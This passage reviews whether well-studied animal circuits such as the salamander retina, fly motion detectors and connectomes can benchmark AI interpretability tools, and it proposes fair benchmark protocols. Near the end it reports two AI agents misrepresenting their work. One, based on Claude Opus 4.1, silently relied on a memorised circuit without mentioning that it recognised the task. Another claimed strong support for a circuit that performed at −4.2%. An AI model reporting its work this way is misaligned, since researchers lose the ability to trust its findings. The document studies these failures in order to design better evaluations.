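Most of the 192 patterns looked like short edges or bars, much like the receptive fields that physiologists had recorded. Olshausen and Field also ran their method on artificial images built from known parts, such as scattered pixels or gratings, and it recovered those parts. This was a good control because it showed that the method does not produce edges from every input.

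The comparison with the brain was weaker. Olshausen and Field had set out to explain the known receptive fields, so the comparison was not blind. They also used no neural recordings and compared the patterns with neurons by general properties, such as angle and size, without pairing each pattern with a neuron.

Methods other than sparse coding also produce oriented receptive fields like those in the cortex. In *Identifying the constraints and redundancies shaping the retinal code*, Lindsey, Ganguli and Deny (2018) trained networks to classify objects. The networks developed oriented receptive fields if their early layers had many more units than the image had pixels. With few units, the receptive fields became round with an opposing surround, as in the retina. So finding edge detectors in both a sparse code and the cortex doesn't show that the cortex uses a sparse code. Amil, Freire and Verschure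 (2024) gave a sparse autoencoder images rather than neural data, and some of its units had tuning like that of place cells, which are active when an animal is in a particular location.

The biological knowledge used as the reference is also incomplete. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* points out that many neurons in the primary visual cortex don't fit either of the two classical types of edge-detecting cell. A method that finds only edge detectors therefore matches what biologists understand best about this area, but may miss the other neurons.

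### Attribution in a model of the salamander retina

Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, used recordings from 26 ganglion cells in three salamander retinas, made while the retinas were shown about 50 minutes of jittering photographs. They trained a convolutional network on each retina's recordings to predict its cells' responses. Each network had eight types of unit in each of its first two layers, which stood in for the neurons between the photoreceptors and the ganglion cells. The predictions were nearly as accurate as the cells' own variability allowed.

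An overlapping team had already developed a way to explain such networks. Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, used integrated gradients to divide the network's response among the units of its first layer:

response = Σ (activity of unit) × (average effect of that unit on the output)

The average is taken over steps from a plain grey screen to the full stimulus, and the contributions add up exactly to the response. There are 10,368 of these units, of eight types. Because a full-screen flash affects every position alike, the researchers could sum the contributions within each type and compare the eight totals. They then built a smaller network from the most important types.

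The study applied the method to four responses that biologists had already found in real retinas. The networks reproduced all four, although they had been trained only on natural images.

| Response | What ganglion cells do | Mechanism found in the network | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency coding | Respond sooner to a larger change in brightness | Delayed inhibition cuts the response short | Already proposed |
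| Motion anticipation | Shift their combined response forward along a moving bar's path | Inhibition suppresses activity behind the bar's leading edge | Already proposed |
| Motion reversal | Fire together soon after a bar turns back | Inhibition cuts off late excitation, so that cells at different distances respond together | Similar to an earlier model based on experiments |
| Omitted stimulus | Fire a burst when a regular series of flashes stops | Three pathways with different timing | New |

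Latency coding shows how inhibition can change the timing of a response. In the invented example below, the strong flash doubles the excitation at every step and also causes delayed inhibition.

| Time step | Weak flash: response | Strong flash: excitation | Strong flash: inhibition | Strong flash: response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

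The peak moves from step 3 to step 2. Without inhibition it would have stayed at step 3, only higher.

Three matches out of four are encouraging, but the reference was mostly earlier theories, some supported by drug experiments, and the researchers knew those theories when they interpreted the attributions. Neither paper reports running the same attribution on an untrained network, which would be an obvious negative control. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained comparison networks on responses to random black and white squares. These networks showed much less latency coding and no omitted stimulus response. The one examined for the omitted stimulus lacked a type of unit that helps to produce the burst in the other networks.

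Even the mechanism for latency coding changed between the papers. Tanaka and colleagues attributed it to fast excitation from an OFF pathway and slow inhibition from an ON pathway. In the later paper, each pathway contributed both excitation and inhibition. This agrees better with the older drug experiments, in which the OFF pathway still showed latency coding after researchers blocked the ON pathway.

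The new explanation of the omitted stimulus response also changed, from two ON types and one OFF type in the 2019 version to two OFF types and one ON type in the 2023 version. Part of the difference may come from how the units were labeled. In the earlier version, a unit was ON if brightening made it increase the ganglion cell's response, whereas the later labels seem to be based on the unit's own response to light. A unit that responds to darkening and inhibits the ganglion cell could therefore be ON under the first rule and OFF under the second. In both versions, the burst's timing depends on a balance between pathways that peak at different times, and a reduced network with three pathways was enough to reproduce it. Testing whether the real retina works this way would require changing those pathways in a retina.

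### Matching model units to recorded neurons

The strongest evidence that the networks resemble the retina internally comes from neurons they were not trained on. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had electrode recordings from 43 interneurons in other salamander retinas: 26 amacrine cells, seven bipolar cells and ten that were one or the other. They gave each network the same flickering checkerboard used in those recordings. For each neuron, they searched all 16 unit types at every position for the unit whose activity correlated best with the recording.

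The best matches between network units and recorded interneurons were about as close as the best matches between two recorded interneurons. The units that matched real neurons best also tended to reappear in networks fitted to other retinas. The test was not formally blind, but measuring a correlation requires much less judgement than comparing pictures.

Choosing the best of many candidates inflates the score, as it did with the microprocessor's 25 known signals. Here there were 15,776 units to choose from, but if a recording contained 1,000 independent moments, the best of that many unrelated units would typically reach a correlation of only about 0.13. A bigger worry is that many retinal neurons have similar round receptive fields, so a generic set of round filters might match them quite well without any training on ganglion cells. Comparing the networks with such a set would show how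 much the training contributed. The score for pairs of real neurons may also be too low a ceiling, because a rare type of cell may have had no cell of the same type among the other 42.

A unit can match a neuron well without having the same connections. Some amacrine cells matched units in the first layer, which corresponds more naturally to bipolar cells, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues don't claim that each layer stands for one class of cell. Units in the network can also excite some targets and inhibit others, which retinal neurons rarely do. In *Unraveling neural coding of dynamic natural visual scenes*, Zheng, Jia and colleagues (2021) fitted retinal responses with a recurrent network instead and concluded that its feedback connections were important. Attribution can't find feedback in a network that has none, so the mechanism it finds depends partly on the choice of network.

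Attribution also can't find a computation that the network never learned. The first networks were trained on jittering photographs, in which nothing moved separately from its background, so they failed to reproduce a known response in which ganglion cells distinguish an object's motion from motion of the whole scene. They reproduced it only after training on films of swimming fish. The method has not yet been tested on the starburst circuit for direction selectivity, because none of the 26 ganglion cells belonged to a direction-selective type.

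### Sparse autoencoders on neural recordings

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to POYO+, a transformer that uses recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice to infer what the animals were seeing or doing. The autoencoder expanded 64 numbers from a late stage of POYO+ into 192 units, kept the 20 most active and reproduced 88.5% of the variation.

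The researchers tested its units using striped patterns that drifted in one of eight directions at one of five rates. A typical unit was active for about 40% of the 40 combinations of direction and rate, compared with 90% for POYO+'s original units. One group of 14 units responded mainly to motion at 270 degrees. Ablating the units for 0 degrees mostly damaged POYO+'s recognition of that direction. But Freeman and colleagues don't count how many of the 192 units match the known tuning of neurons. Because direction is circular, separate units for 0 and 270 degrees may also be pieces of one curved feature, as in the fly's heading circuit.

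It is also unclear how much these units reveal about the mouse. Freeman and colleagues measured each unit's tuning against POYO+'s predictions instead of the patterns the mouse saw, and POYO+ predicted the direction correctly only about 45% of the time (chance is 12.5%). They used only fairly confident predictions, but those can still be wrong. The autoencoder sits just before the final step that produces the prediction, so it would be surprising if its units were unrelated to direction. An autoencoder trained on a version of POYO+ with shuffled stimulus labels would be a useful control.

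Freeman and colleagues made one comparison with biology. Earlier work had found that VIP cells, a type of inhibitory neuron, are more strongly tuned to direction than another type, SST cells. They therefore expected autoencoder units associated with VIP cells to have more and larger negative weights in a classifier for direction, and found this in all eight autoencoders they trained. However, all eight analysed the same transformer, so together they amount to only one test of the biology. A negative weight also means only that the unit's activity is evidence against a direction, and need not correspond to a neuron inhibiting anything.

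*Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025), an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes a sparse autoencoder called DUNL that works directly on neural recordings. It treats a neuron's activity as a sum of short response shapes that can occur at different times and strengths. One test used dopamine neurons, which respond both to how noticeable an event is (its salience) and to how rewarding it is (its value). Suppose salience adds 4, 1 and 0 spikes in three successive moments, and each unit of value adds 0, 2 and 3. A small reward with a value of 1 then produces 4, 3 and 3 spikes, and a large one with a value of 2 produces 4, 5 and 6. An experimenter who counted all the spikes would get 10 and 15, and might conclude that the neuron's response to value was only one and a half times as large for the large reward, but separating the two shapes shows that it doubled.

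DUNL separated dopamine responses into salience and value. This agrees with earlier findings, but the researchers knew what to expect, and a person normally has to label the components. Ba asks whether these components are the true ones. Experiments with controlled events offer a firmer check because the experimenter knows when each event happened. For example, DUNL detected events from the activity of thalamic neurons while researchers stimulated a mouse's whiskers.

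Natural behaviour provides no such list of events. *Sparse autoencoders for mechanistic insights on neural computation in naturalistic experiments* (Costa, Matias and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless applies the approach to dopamine signals from freely behaving mice. *A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery* (Pouget, Bhagat and Molas-Medina) tests a similar tool on synthetic data and recovers the true features, which shows that the tool works when its assumptions hold.

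Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, use features from language models to interpret the brain's responses to language. Those responses can help test whether a feature is useful for describing the brain, but they can't show that it is the right description of the language model.

*Sparse component analysis* (Musacchio, 2026) describes a method by Andrew Zimnik and colleagues that looks for signals shared across many neurons and favours those active only some of the time. Suppose one signal has the values 1 and 0 at two moments, and another has 0 and 1. Two mixtures of these signals, with values 0.71 and 0.71, and 0.71 and −0.71, would rebuild the recordings equally well. The absolute values add up to 2 for the original signals and about 2.83 for the mixtures, so a sparsity penalty is lower for the originals.

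This only works if the signals sometimes occur separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs the data can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For instance, if every tone in an experiment came with a reward, the recordings alone could not show which part of the response was caused by the tone.

### Known circuits found from wiring alone

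Other methods need no recordings. Pospisil and colleagues looked for important circuits in the fly's connectome by treating it as a simple network in which each neuron adds up its inputs:

r(t + 1) = W r(t)

Here r is the activity of every neuron, and W contains the synapse counts, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. They looked for eigenvectors, patterns of activity that this rule only multiplies by a single number, the eigenvalue. Patterns with large eigenvalues should have the largest and longest-lasting effects on the brain.

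The top pattern involved mainly four inhibitory neurons in a region that processes motion. In simulations by Pospisil and colleagues, two of these neurons stayed active when there was back-to-front motion on one side of the fly, but were suppressed when it was on both sides. The circuit could therefore compare motion across the two eyes. The method had rediscovered a circuit that other researchers had recently proposed after studying the region's wiring.

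Another pattern, ranked 45th, consisted of the heading circuit's ring neurons, which carry visual signals. Biologists already knew that these neurons all inhibit one another. In a simulation, the neuron with the strongest input silenced the others, which would let the fly select one part of the visual scene.

To see why the method finds such groups, suppose nine neurons inhibit one another with strength w. If all nine have an activity of 1, each receives −8w, so the pattern is multiplied by −8w. If one neuron has an activity of 1, another −1 and the rest 0, the pattern is multiplied by only w. The first pattern therefore ranks much higher because its multiplier is larger in magnitude, regardless of what the neurons do in the animal. The eigenvectors identify strongly connected groups, but the researchers needed existing knowledge of the neurons' visual inputs to work out a function.

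Pospisil and colleagues call the rediscovery anecdotal. They interpreted two patterns out of hundreds and didn't start with a list of known circuits, so there is no way to calculate a success rate. The ranking was automatic, but they chose the second pattern because they were looking for another circuit that might select between stimuli. The top patterns were fairly stable when they altered the connectome slightly. This rules out some measurement errors as an explanation, but it doesn't show how often a random group of closely connected neurons would look like a known circuit.

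*Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) predicted the function of neurons before anyone had published recordings of their responses to light. Physiologists had recorded from fewer than 20% of the more than 200 cell types in the fly's optic lobe, which contains the layers of neurons behind the eye. Seung studied three types of Dm3 cell, whose strongest input comes from Tm1 cells. Each facet of the eye has one Tm1 cell, so counting the synapses a Dm3 cell receives from each Tm1 cell gives a map of the parts of the visual field it should respond to.

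The maps were about four times as long as they were wide, and each Dm3 type's maps had their own angle. Seung therefore predicted that Dm3 cells respond best to dark edges or bars at those angles. If a cell receives 10 synapses from each of three Tm1 cells in a vertical line, a vertical bar can activate all 30 synapses at once, while a thin horizontal bar can activate only 10. Seung made similar predictions for three types of TmY cell, which receive signals from both Tm1 and Dm3.

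These predictions depend mainly on which parts of the eye a cell is connected to, so they may be more reliable than attempts to predict the size of a response, which failed badly in the worm. But Seung assumes that direct connections determine where a cell responds and that longer routes only modify the response. If indirect excitation also drives the cells, their receptive fields will be longer than predicted, and a separate prediction about how stimuli beyond the ends of the receptive field strengthen the response will fail.

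When Seung published the predictions for Dm3 and TmY, no one had yet tested them with recordings. Existing recordings could check only the prediction for LC15, a cell type further along the pathway. LC15 receives signals from all three TmY types, so it should respond to bars at any angle. It does, but Seung already knew this. Another type, LC10e, could detect corners if it needs both of its main TmY inputs to be active. If either input is enough, it would instead respond to edges at two different angles. The connectome doesn't give the cell's threshold, so only a recording can show which is correct.

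## What a fair benchmark needs and where the comparison with AI models fails

The systems described so far differ a lot in how well people understand them and in what an experimenter can do to them. A "no" in the last column of the table means nobody seems to have published a score.

| System | Settled knowledge | What experimenters can change | Components | Has an interpretability tool been scored on it? |
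|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOS 6502 processor | All four kinds | Any transistor, in simulation | 3,510 transistors | Neuroscience methods yes, sparse autoencoders no |
| Planted circuits | Function, algorithm, and which component does each step | Everything | 86 small transformers in one collection | Yes, five circuit-finding tools |
| Mouse retina, direction selectivity | Function and most of the wiring | Chosen cell types, with drugs, lasers or genes | About 120 cell types in the whole retina | No |
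| Fly motion detectors (T4 and T5) | Function and the main wiring | Chosen cell types, with genes | About 750 columns, each with more than 60 cell types | Only in models |
| flyvis | Wiring and physical mechanism; function is measurable | Everything | 45,669 neurons | Yes, two attribution methods and one that recovers parameters |
| Fly heading circuit | Function and the general plan of the wiring; strong evidence for the algorithm | Chosen cell types, with light or genes | Three main cell types around a ring | Only in models |
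| Crab and lobster stomach rhythm | Function, wiring and the outline of the algorithm | Any conductance in simulation, fewer in the animal | About 30 neurons | No |
| Worm | Wiring, and the function of the touch reflex | Single neurons, with a laser or a pulse of light | 302 neurons | No |

Researchers have scored interpretability tools only on simulations and artificial networks, where they can change any part and measure the result. In animals, biologists know most about function and wiring and least about the algorithm, which is what AI researchers most want to learn. The algorithm is fully known only for the chip and the planted circuits, because engineers wrote it down before building them. No system in the table has both a known algorithm and the size and variety of a language model.

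### Whether a result carries over

The case for biological benchmarks rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. Biologists know how the circuit works.
2. They found out without using the tool under test.
3. The circuit is similar enough to an AI model.
4. So a tool's success or failure on the circuit is evidence about how it would do on an AI model.

The first premise is true of some parts of each circuit. A benchmark can safely use the direction that T4c prefers in flies, but not the source of T5's inhibition. Even so, the best biological answers are better established than many published answers about language models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI agent's explanations with those from earlier studies of language-model circuits. One study had described a certain attention head as attending to the previous token (a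 word or piece of a word). On 150 samples of ordinary text, that head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time, so a tool that gave it a different label might have been right.

The second premise holds for gradient attribution and sparse autoencoders, which biologists did not use to work out these circuits. It is weaker for ablation, which they used constantly, so an ablation tool's results may match theirs because both contain the same mistakes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing also disrupts downstream regions, so it doesn't isolate what the silenced region does. A fair test of an ablation tool needs a reference answer supported by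 other evidence, such as the recordings and wiring maps that implicate starburst cells.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Levy and Currie distinguish theoretical models, which scientists justify by an explicit analogy with the target, from model organisms such as the fruit fly, which they justify by empirical extrapolation. That extrapolation often relies on shared ancestry. For example, a fly gene may work like a human one because both descend from the same gene. Flies and language models have no common ancestor, so shared ancestry can't justify extrapolating from one to the other.

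A more general difficulty is that to know a fly is a good stand-in for a language model, a researcher would need to know how the language model works, and then wouldn't need the fly. Trott discusses this problem, raised by the philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. *Models and mechanisms* proposes a solution called comparative process tracing, in which researchers compare the two mechanisms at the steps where they are most likely to differ, without first having to understand the whole target system.

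A fly circuit can work well as a benchmark for interpretability tools, even though language models don't need to detect motion as a fly does, because researchers extrapolate from the tools' errors. An error found in the fly is relevant to a language model if whatever caused it is also present there, and a researcher can often check that directly. For example, simple gradient attribution gives no credit to inhibition that keeps a cell completely silent. A researcher can count how many units in a language model are silent on a given input without knowing what any of them do.

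### Failure and success are different evidence

Failing an easy test usually tells us more about a tool than passing it. Suppose half of a group of tools are reliable on language models, and that 95% of the reliable tools and 60% of the unreliable ones pass an easy test that suits them. A tool that passes then has a 61% chance of being reliable, while a tool that fails has an 11% chance. On a test that doesn't suit the tools, the reliable ones do hardly better than the others, so the result tells us little.

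| Test | Reliable tools that pass | Unreliable tools that pass | Chance that a tool is reliable if it passes | Chance that it is reliable if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and suitable | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Unsuitable | 65% | 60% | 52% | 47% |

If a tool has a 50% chance of working before it is tested on data that fit its assumptions, passing raises that chance only a little, while failing lowers it a lot. The poor results that Korznikov and colleagues reported for autoencoders on synthetic data are so damaging because the data fitted the autoencoders' assumptions exactly.

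If a biological test is unsuitable for a tool, even failure is almost no evidence against the tool. A test can be unsuitable because it has too little data. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their language-model autoencoders on 500 million tokens, far more data than any recording from a few dozen retinal cells contains. The tool may also need something that can't be obtained from an animal, such as gradients. The researcher then has to fit a model to the recordings first, and the tool may fail because of flaws in that model. And if the reference answer is disputed, a tool that seems to fail may be correct.

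Success on a test carries over best to the real task when the test was harder in every way that matters. If a tool can recover connections from noisy recordings of a fifth of a network's neurons, it should do so more easily from complete, noiseless recordings. But most biological circuits are harder to analyze than language models in some ways and easier in others. For example, passing a test on the retina shows that a tool can handle noise, but not that it can separate thousands of overlapping features.

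### Where animals and AI models differ

Biologists sort neurons into types, and neurons of the same type do much the same thing. The 1.5 million connections in flyvis fall into only 604 classes, so Dhawan could measure the effect of every class. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 feedforward layers, or 458,752 in total, and none of them is labeled. Testing every pair would take about 105 billion experiments. A tool that receives the fly's cell types as input therefore starts with much of the work already done. A benchmark can correct for this by withholding the types. The task can still be feasible, since Allier and colleagues' method sorted most of the neurons in flyvis correctly without that information.

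T4 cells also detect motion whatever else the fly is doing, whereas a language model uses many of its parts for several tasks. An experimenter who studies only one task may give such a part too narrow a label, like the "program Y gate" in the two-bit adder. But some parts of language models do one general job for many tasks. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites the discovery of 28 neurons in one layer of Llama that perform addition both in arithmetic and in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The 6502 may be a better model of this than the fly, since all its programs share one adder.

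AI researchers also have far better data. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages of studying artificial networks, beginning with the ability to record every neuron's response to any number of stimuli. Neuroscientists can record only some neurons for a limited time, and the recordings are noisy. If a tool fails on a real retina because of noise, that failure shouldn't count against it in a language model. Failures on the 6502 and flyvis are more relevant, because researchers had complete recordings of both and still struggled to explain them.

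The least settled difference is between evolution and training. In online discussions, some people argue that brains are easier to divide into parts than artificial networks, because brains have modules that do a particular job in roughly the same place in every individual and have a limited ability to rewire themselves. Training faces fewer constraints and could produce a network that is efficient but hard to separate into parts. Others reply that brains have to survive physical damage, which might also make them spread a function across many parts, and that engineers sometimes train artificial networks with random units switched off.

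The evidence from flyvis is mixed. Its preferred directions matched the fly's more often than chance, but less than half the time. Hu and colleagues also cite studies of language models in which circuits kept much the same algorithm across training and model sizes, even though different components carried it out. If that is common, a tool should be better at recovering the algorithm than at identifying the same parts in every model.

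### Superposition and the neuron basis

The strongest objection to biological benchmarks is that they lack superposition, which is the problem sparse autoencoders are supposed to solve. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define it by the directions of the features and by whether a decoder can read each feature back. They describe a case in which a single number stores two features, which works roughly as follows. Suppose the number is

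h = f₁ − f₂

where each feature is 0 when it is absent and positive when it is present. If h is positive, the decoder reports f₁ = h, and if h is negative, it reports f₂ = −h. This fails only when both features are present. If each is present one time in 100, independently of the other, both are present one time in 10,000, so the scheme almost always works. A decoder restricted to multiplying h by a constant would recover only half of the variation in each feature. Superposition therefore depends on features being rare and on a nonlinear decoder.

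Neurons can respond to several features without superposition. Suppose one feature raises the activity of neurons 1 and 2 equally, and another raises neuron 1 and lowers neuron 2 by the same amount. Both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions are at right angles, so a linear decoder can separate them perfectly. A biological circuit with neurons like these could test whether a tool finds such directions, but not whether it can handle more features than neurons. Nobody has shown that T4 cells or the heading ring represent more features than they have neurons.

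Three studies from 2026 suggest that neurons in language models are easier to interpret than many researchers thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of autoencoder features. A feedforward layer first computes the activity of its neurons, then mixes these values to produce its output. Earlier comparisons had used the mixed output. Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves and found circuits about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap between neuron and feature circuits with a better attribution method, which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear approximation suited to the current input.

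Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B came close to reproducing the whole model's behaviour on sentences where a verb has to agree with its subject. They also asked the model questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For most of 50 such questions, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state by changing one neuron. These tasks are simple and use fixed sentence patterns, though, and the researchers accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

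Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce a feedforward layer's output from its input. Many of the transcoders' features turned out to be single neurons. In the later layers of Google's Gemma models, these features made up 58% of feature activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They also tended to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, while the other features mostly didn't.

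But neurons did much worse on very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For each phrase, they chose the feature and the neuron that best detected it, then checked the text that activated each most strongly. The transcoder feature responded to the phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never did. Few features matched single neurons in early layers, and a neuron's weaker activity was a less reliable guide to what it represents.

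Shilov and colleagues tested how far the idea extends beyond chosen tasks. They used attribution on ten million pieces of text to find groups of neurons that tend to matter together, then ablated the groups on new text. One group of six neurons promotes words that begin with a vowel when the previous word is "an". The model's predictions hardly changed when the researchers removed all the other neurons in the six layers involved, except four that rank among the most important neurons for more than a fifth of all texts. Removing all six neurons in the group changed the predictions a lot, but removing any one of them did almost nothing. As in the retina, an experimenter who ablated parts one at a time would have missed them.

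Across all the new text, such groups explained the contribution of at least one layer in only 10.3% of cases, and of at least twelve layers in 3.3%. Limits of the search may explain some of the remaining cases, but it would be rash to assume they explain all of them. The objection from superposition is therefore weaker than it looked for common behaviours and for later layers, but still strong for rare, specific concepts. This makes biological circuits better suited to testing attribution and ablation on neurons than to testing sparse autoencoders, which need to be tested on synthetic data with known overlapping features.

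### When the analyst already knows the answer

A drawback of using well-studied circuits as tests is that the answers are in textbooks. People who interpreted attributions in the salamander retina knew the existing theories. The language models that now label features and run experiments were probably trained on text describing those theories too.

Haklay and colleagues used an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in 2025, to explain the parts of known language-model circuits. When they asked Claude about one famous circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the individual attention heads and their roles, which is clear evidence that it had learned the circuit in training. GPT-5, which they used to mark the answers, also showed signs of this. During the analysis itself, Claude never mentioned recognising the task and mostly used different terms from the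 original paper. A researcher who read only its reports could easily have missed the problem.

The researchers tested whether the agent used its evidence by mixing the results of its experiments with scrambled results. Its accuracy barely changed until the scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, and then it fell sharply. An agent that relied entirely on memory would not have got worse, but the steady accuracy before that point could mean either that the agent read noisy results well or that it used memory to make up for the scrambled ones.

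Good guesses cause a similar problem even when a model hasn't memorized the answer. A model that learns it is looking at a fly's motion detectors could reasonably guess that there are four preferred directions. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce astrophysics papers, measures this by asking agents for their best guesses without letting them run code. They guessed fewer than 9% of the answers correctly. The test normally hides the key numbers in the papers, and when it didn't, some agents scored 15 to 20% higher by copying them. A preferred direction is much easier to guess than the many exact numbers in astrophysics papers, because there are only four to choose from.

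### A fair protocol

Hiding the names of the cells is a first step, but it may not be enough, because 721 columns in a hexagonal pattern are a strong clue to the circuit's identity. Changing the correct answer is a better safeguard. In the rotated version of flyvis that Liu built, for example, the cell that corresponds to an upward detector prefers downward motion. A tool that repeats the textbook answer instead of measuring the cell's response will get this wrong.

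Whatever clues remain, the organisers can estimate their effect by asking the same analyst or AI agent for an answer without the data. A corrected score is then

corrected score = (score with data − score without data) / (1 − score without data)

An agent that gets 70% right with the data and 40% without it has a corrected score of 0.5, because the improvement is half of the difference between guessing and a perfect score.

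The organisers should write the reference answer before anyone runs a tool, and mark the parts that biologists dispute so that nobody scores them. They should also state what result would count as failure. Dhawan wrote down predictions before each analysis and reported the ones that failed, but no outside party recorded when the predictions were made. A public benchmark could have an outside party hold the predictions.

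A fair benchmark needs scrambled networks as controls, to catch tools that find the same circuit in every network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders often scored about as well on random transformers as on trained ones. For flyvis, the untrained network that Niimi built can serve as this control.

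*Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) notes that a control with scrambled wiring is informative only about the properties that the scrambling destroys. One common method takes two connections, from A to C and from B to D, and swaps their targets, giving A to D and B to C. Every neuron keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections, so any remaining difference between the networks must come from which neurons connect to which. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) adds a stricter version that allows swaps only between connections that join the same two classes of cell. A tool that reports the same mechanism after the strict swaps has found something about the cell classes. If its report changes, it was probably detecting more precise wiring.

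The scrambled networks also need a fair choice of parameters. Otherwise, a tool might find no motion circuit in one simply because its parameters are wrong. In the comparison by Dhiman, a random network was much more active than the real one when both started from parameters trained on the real wiring. The difference in mean activity fell from 1.21 to 0.03 when both started from the same random parameters, and it vanished when the random network also kept each neuron's number of connections.

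Liu shows that tuning each network separately may still not be enough. One of Liu's models learns about odours using the wiring of the mushroom body, a part of the fly's brain involved in learning. For the control, Liu shuffled which neurons carried the odour signals to the output. The table gives the real wiring's advantage over the control in how accurately the model remembered the odours.

| How the researcher chose the unmeasured settings | Advantage of the real wiring |
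|---|---|
| Tuned for the real wiring, then used for both | +0.09 |
| Tuned separately for each wiring | +0.09 |
| Tuned separately, but only within the range that recordings from flies allow | −0.09 |

At the settings closest to the recordings, the model with the real wiring failed to learn at all, so the model must be missing something. The reversal therefore doesn't mean that the fly's wiring is bad for learning. Separate dopamine signals for reward and punishment helped learning under all three rules, and the heading circuit needed its ring-like wiring under every rule tested. A benchmark should use comparisons like these, whose results hold across the rules tested.

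A benchmark should also test tools on several trained versions of the same network, with the correct answers measured separately for each, because the 50 flyvis models don't all work the same way.

Finally, the scores should be separate for each kind of knowledge. A disguised version of flyvis could use the following checks.

| Kind of knowledge | Example of a claim | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
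| Function | Unit 17 responds most to upward motion | Measure the unit in this trained version |
| Wiring | Connection 212 matters more than connection 40 | Replace each connection with a stated value and compare the effects |
| Algorithm | Unit 17 compares two points after different delays | Use the claim to predict responses to new stimuli and new ablations |
| Physical mechanism | Unit 5 only subtracts from unit 17's voltage | Read the model's equations |

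If a benchmark scored function and algorithm separately, a tool could earn full marks for function and none for the algorithm. This would help readers avoid mistaking a good list of labels for an explanation. Shi and colleagues similarly grade claims about features, from showing that the network contains some information to explaining how the network uses it. The stronger claims require an experiment that changes the feature and measures the effect on the network's behaviour.

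Scorers should also check that a report's conclusions follow from its evidence. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an AI agent that claimed strong support for its proposed circuit, although the circuit's measured performance was −4.2%. In another report, ablating the supposedly important circuit had 0.73 times the effect of a random ablation. A scorer who compared only the final explanation with the textbook could have given either report high marks.

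### Can interpretability have a scoreboard?

Researchers have argued for years about whether a numerical score can show which interpretability methods work. A 2020 article by Chris Olah and colleagues, quoted in the Dynamically Typed newsletter item *Distill*, describes two common proposals. Deep learning researchers tend to want an "interpretability benchmark", while researchers who study how people use computers may prefer tests with users. Olah and colleagues favoured a third approach, treating interpretability as a natural science like biology.

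In a later online debate, one side argued that sloppy methods do little harm in most of machine learning because public benchmarks quickly expose bad ideas, but that interpretability lacks this protection. Several interpretability methods became popular and then stalled when follow-up work showed that the insights were noise or held only in hand-picked cases. On this view, researchers have to design their own safeguards for each study, as natural scientists do. One example cited was the study of the 6502 chip, in which standard methods gave plausible results but missed how the chip works.

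The other side, which included a developer of InterpBench, replied that known systems provide the missing way to score interpretability tools. They argued that if researchers can build a realistic enough network with a known mechanism, they can check which tools find it, and this removes most other doubts.

The sceptics answered that if researchers train a network in the normal way, they can't be sure which algorithm it learned, but if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, they can't be sure that it resembles a normal network. The sceptics still thought such tests were well worth building, but they didn't think anyone could trust the scores enough to optimize for them alone.

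Animal circuits avoid part of this dilemma, because biologists have worked out much of the retina's algorithm even though nobody imposed one on it. However, these circuits differ more from language models. flyvis is another compromise, with normal training and measurable effects but no written algorithm. *on model organisms 1* makes the related point that researchers working with deliberately altered language models should say whether they are studying the alteration itself or using the altered model to learn about other models, because the two aims need different evidence.

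Another objection in the debate was that running a network already predicts its behaviour perfectly. That is a good reason not to score explanations only on how well they predict ordinary behaviour. But running a network shows what it does only on the inputs someone has tried, and a correct account of the algorithm should also help predict what it does on others.

A scoreboard seems reasonable for ruling tools out. A tool that reports the same circuit in trained and untrained networks, or gives the textbook direction in a rotated fly, can be rejected without further argument about realism. A scoreboard is much less reliable for choosing between the remaining tools. Patching connections one at a time came first on one language-model task but did worse than random scores on a planted circuit for the same task, so the winner can depend on which test the organisers chose. The ranking would become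 even less reliable once developers began tuning their tools to it, because there are few well-understood circuits and each can serve as an unseen test only once.
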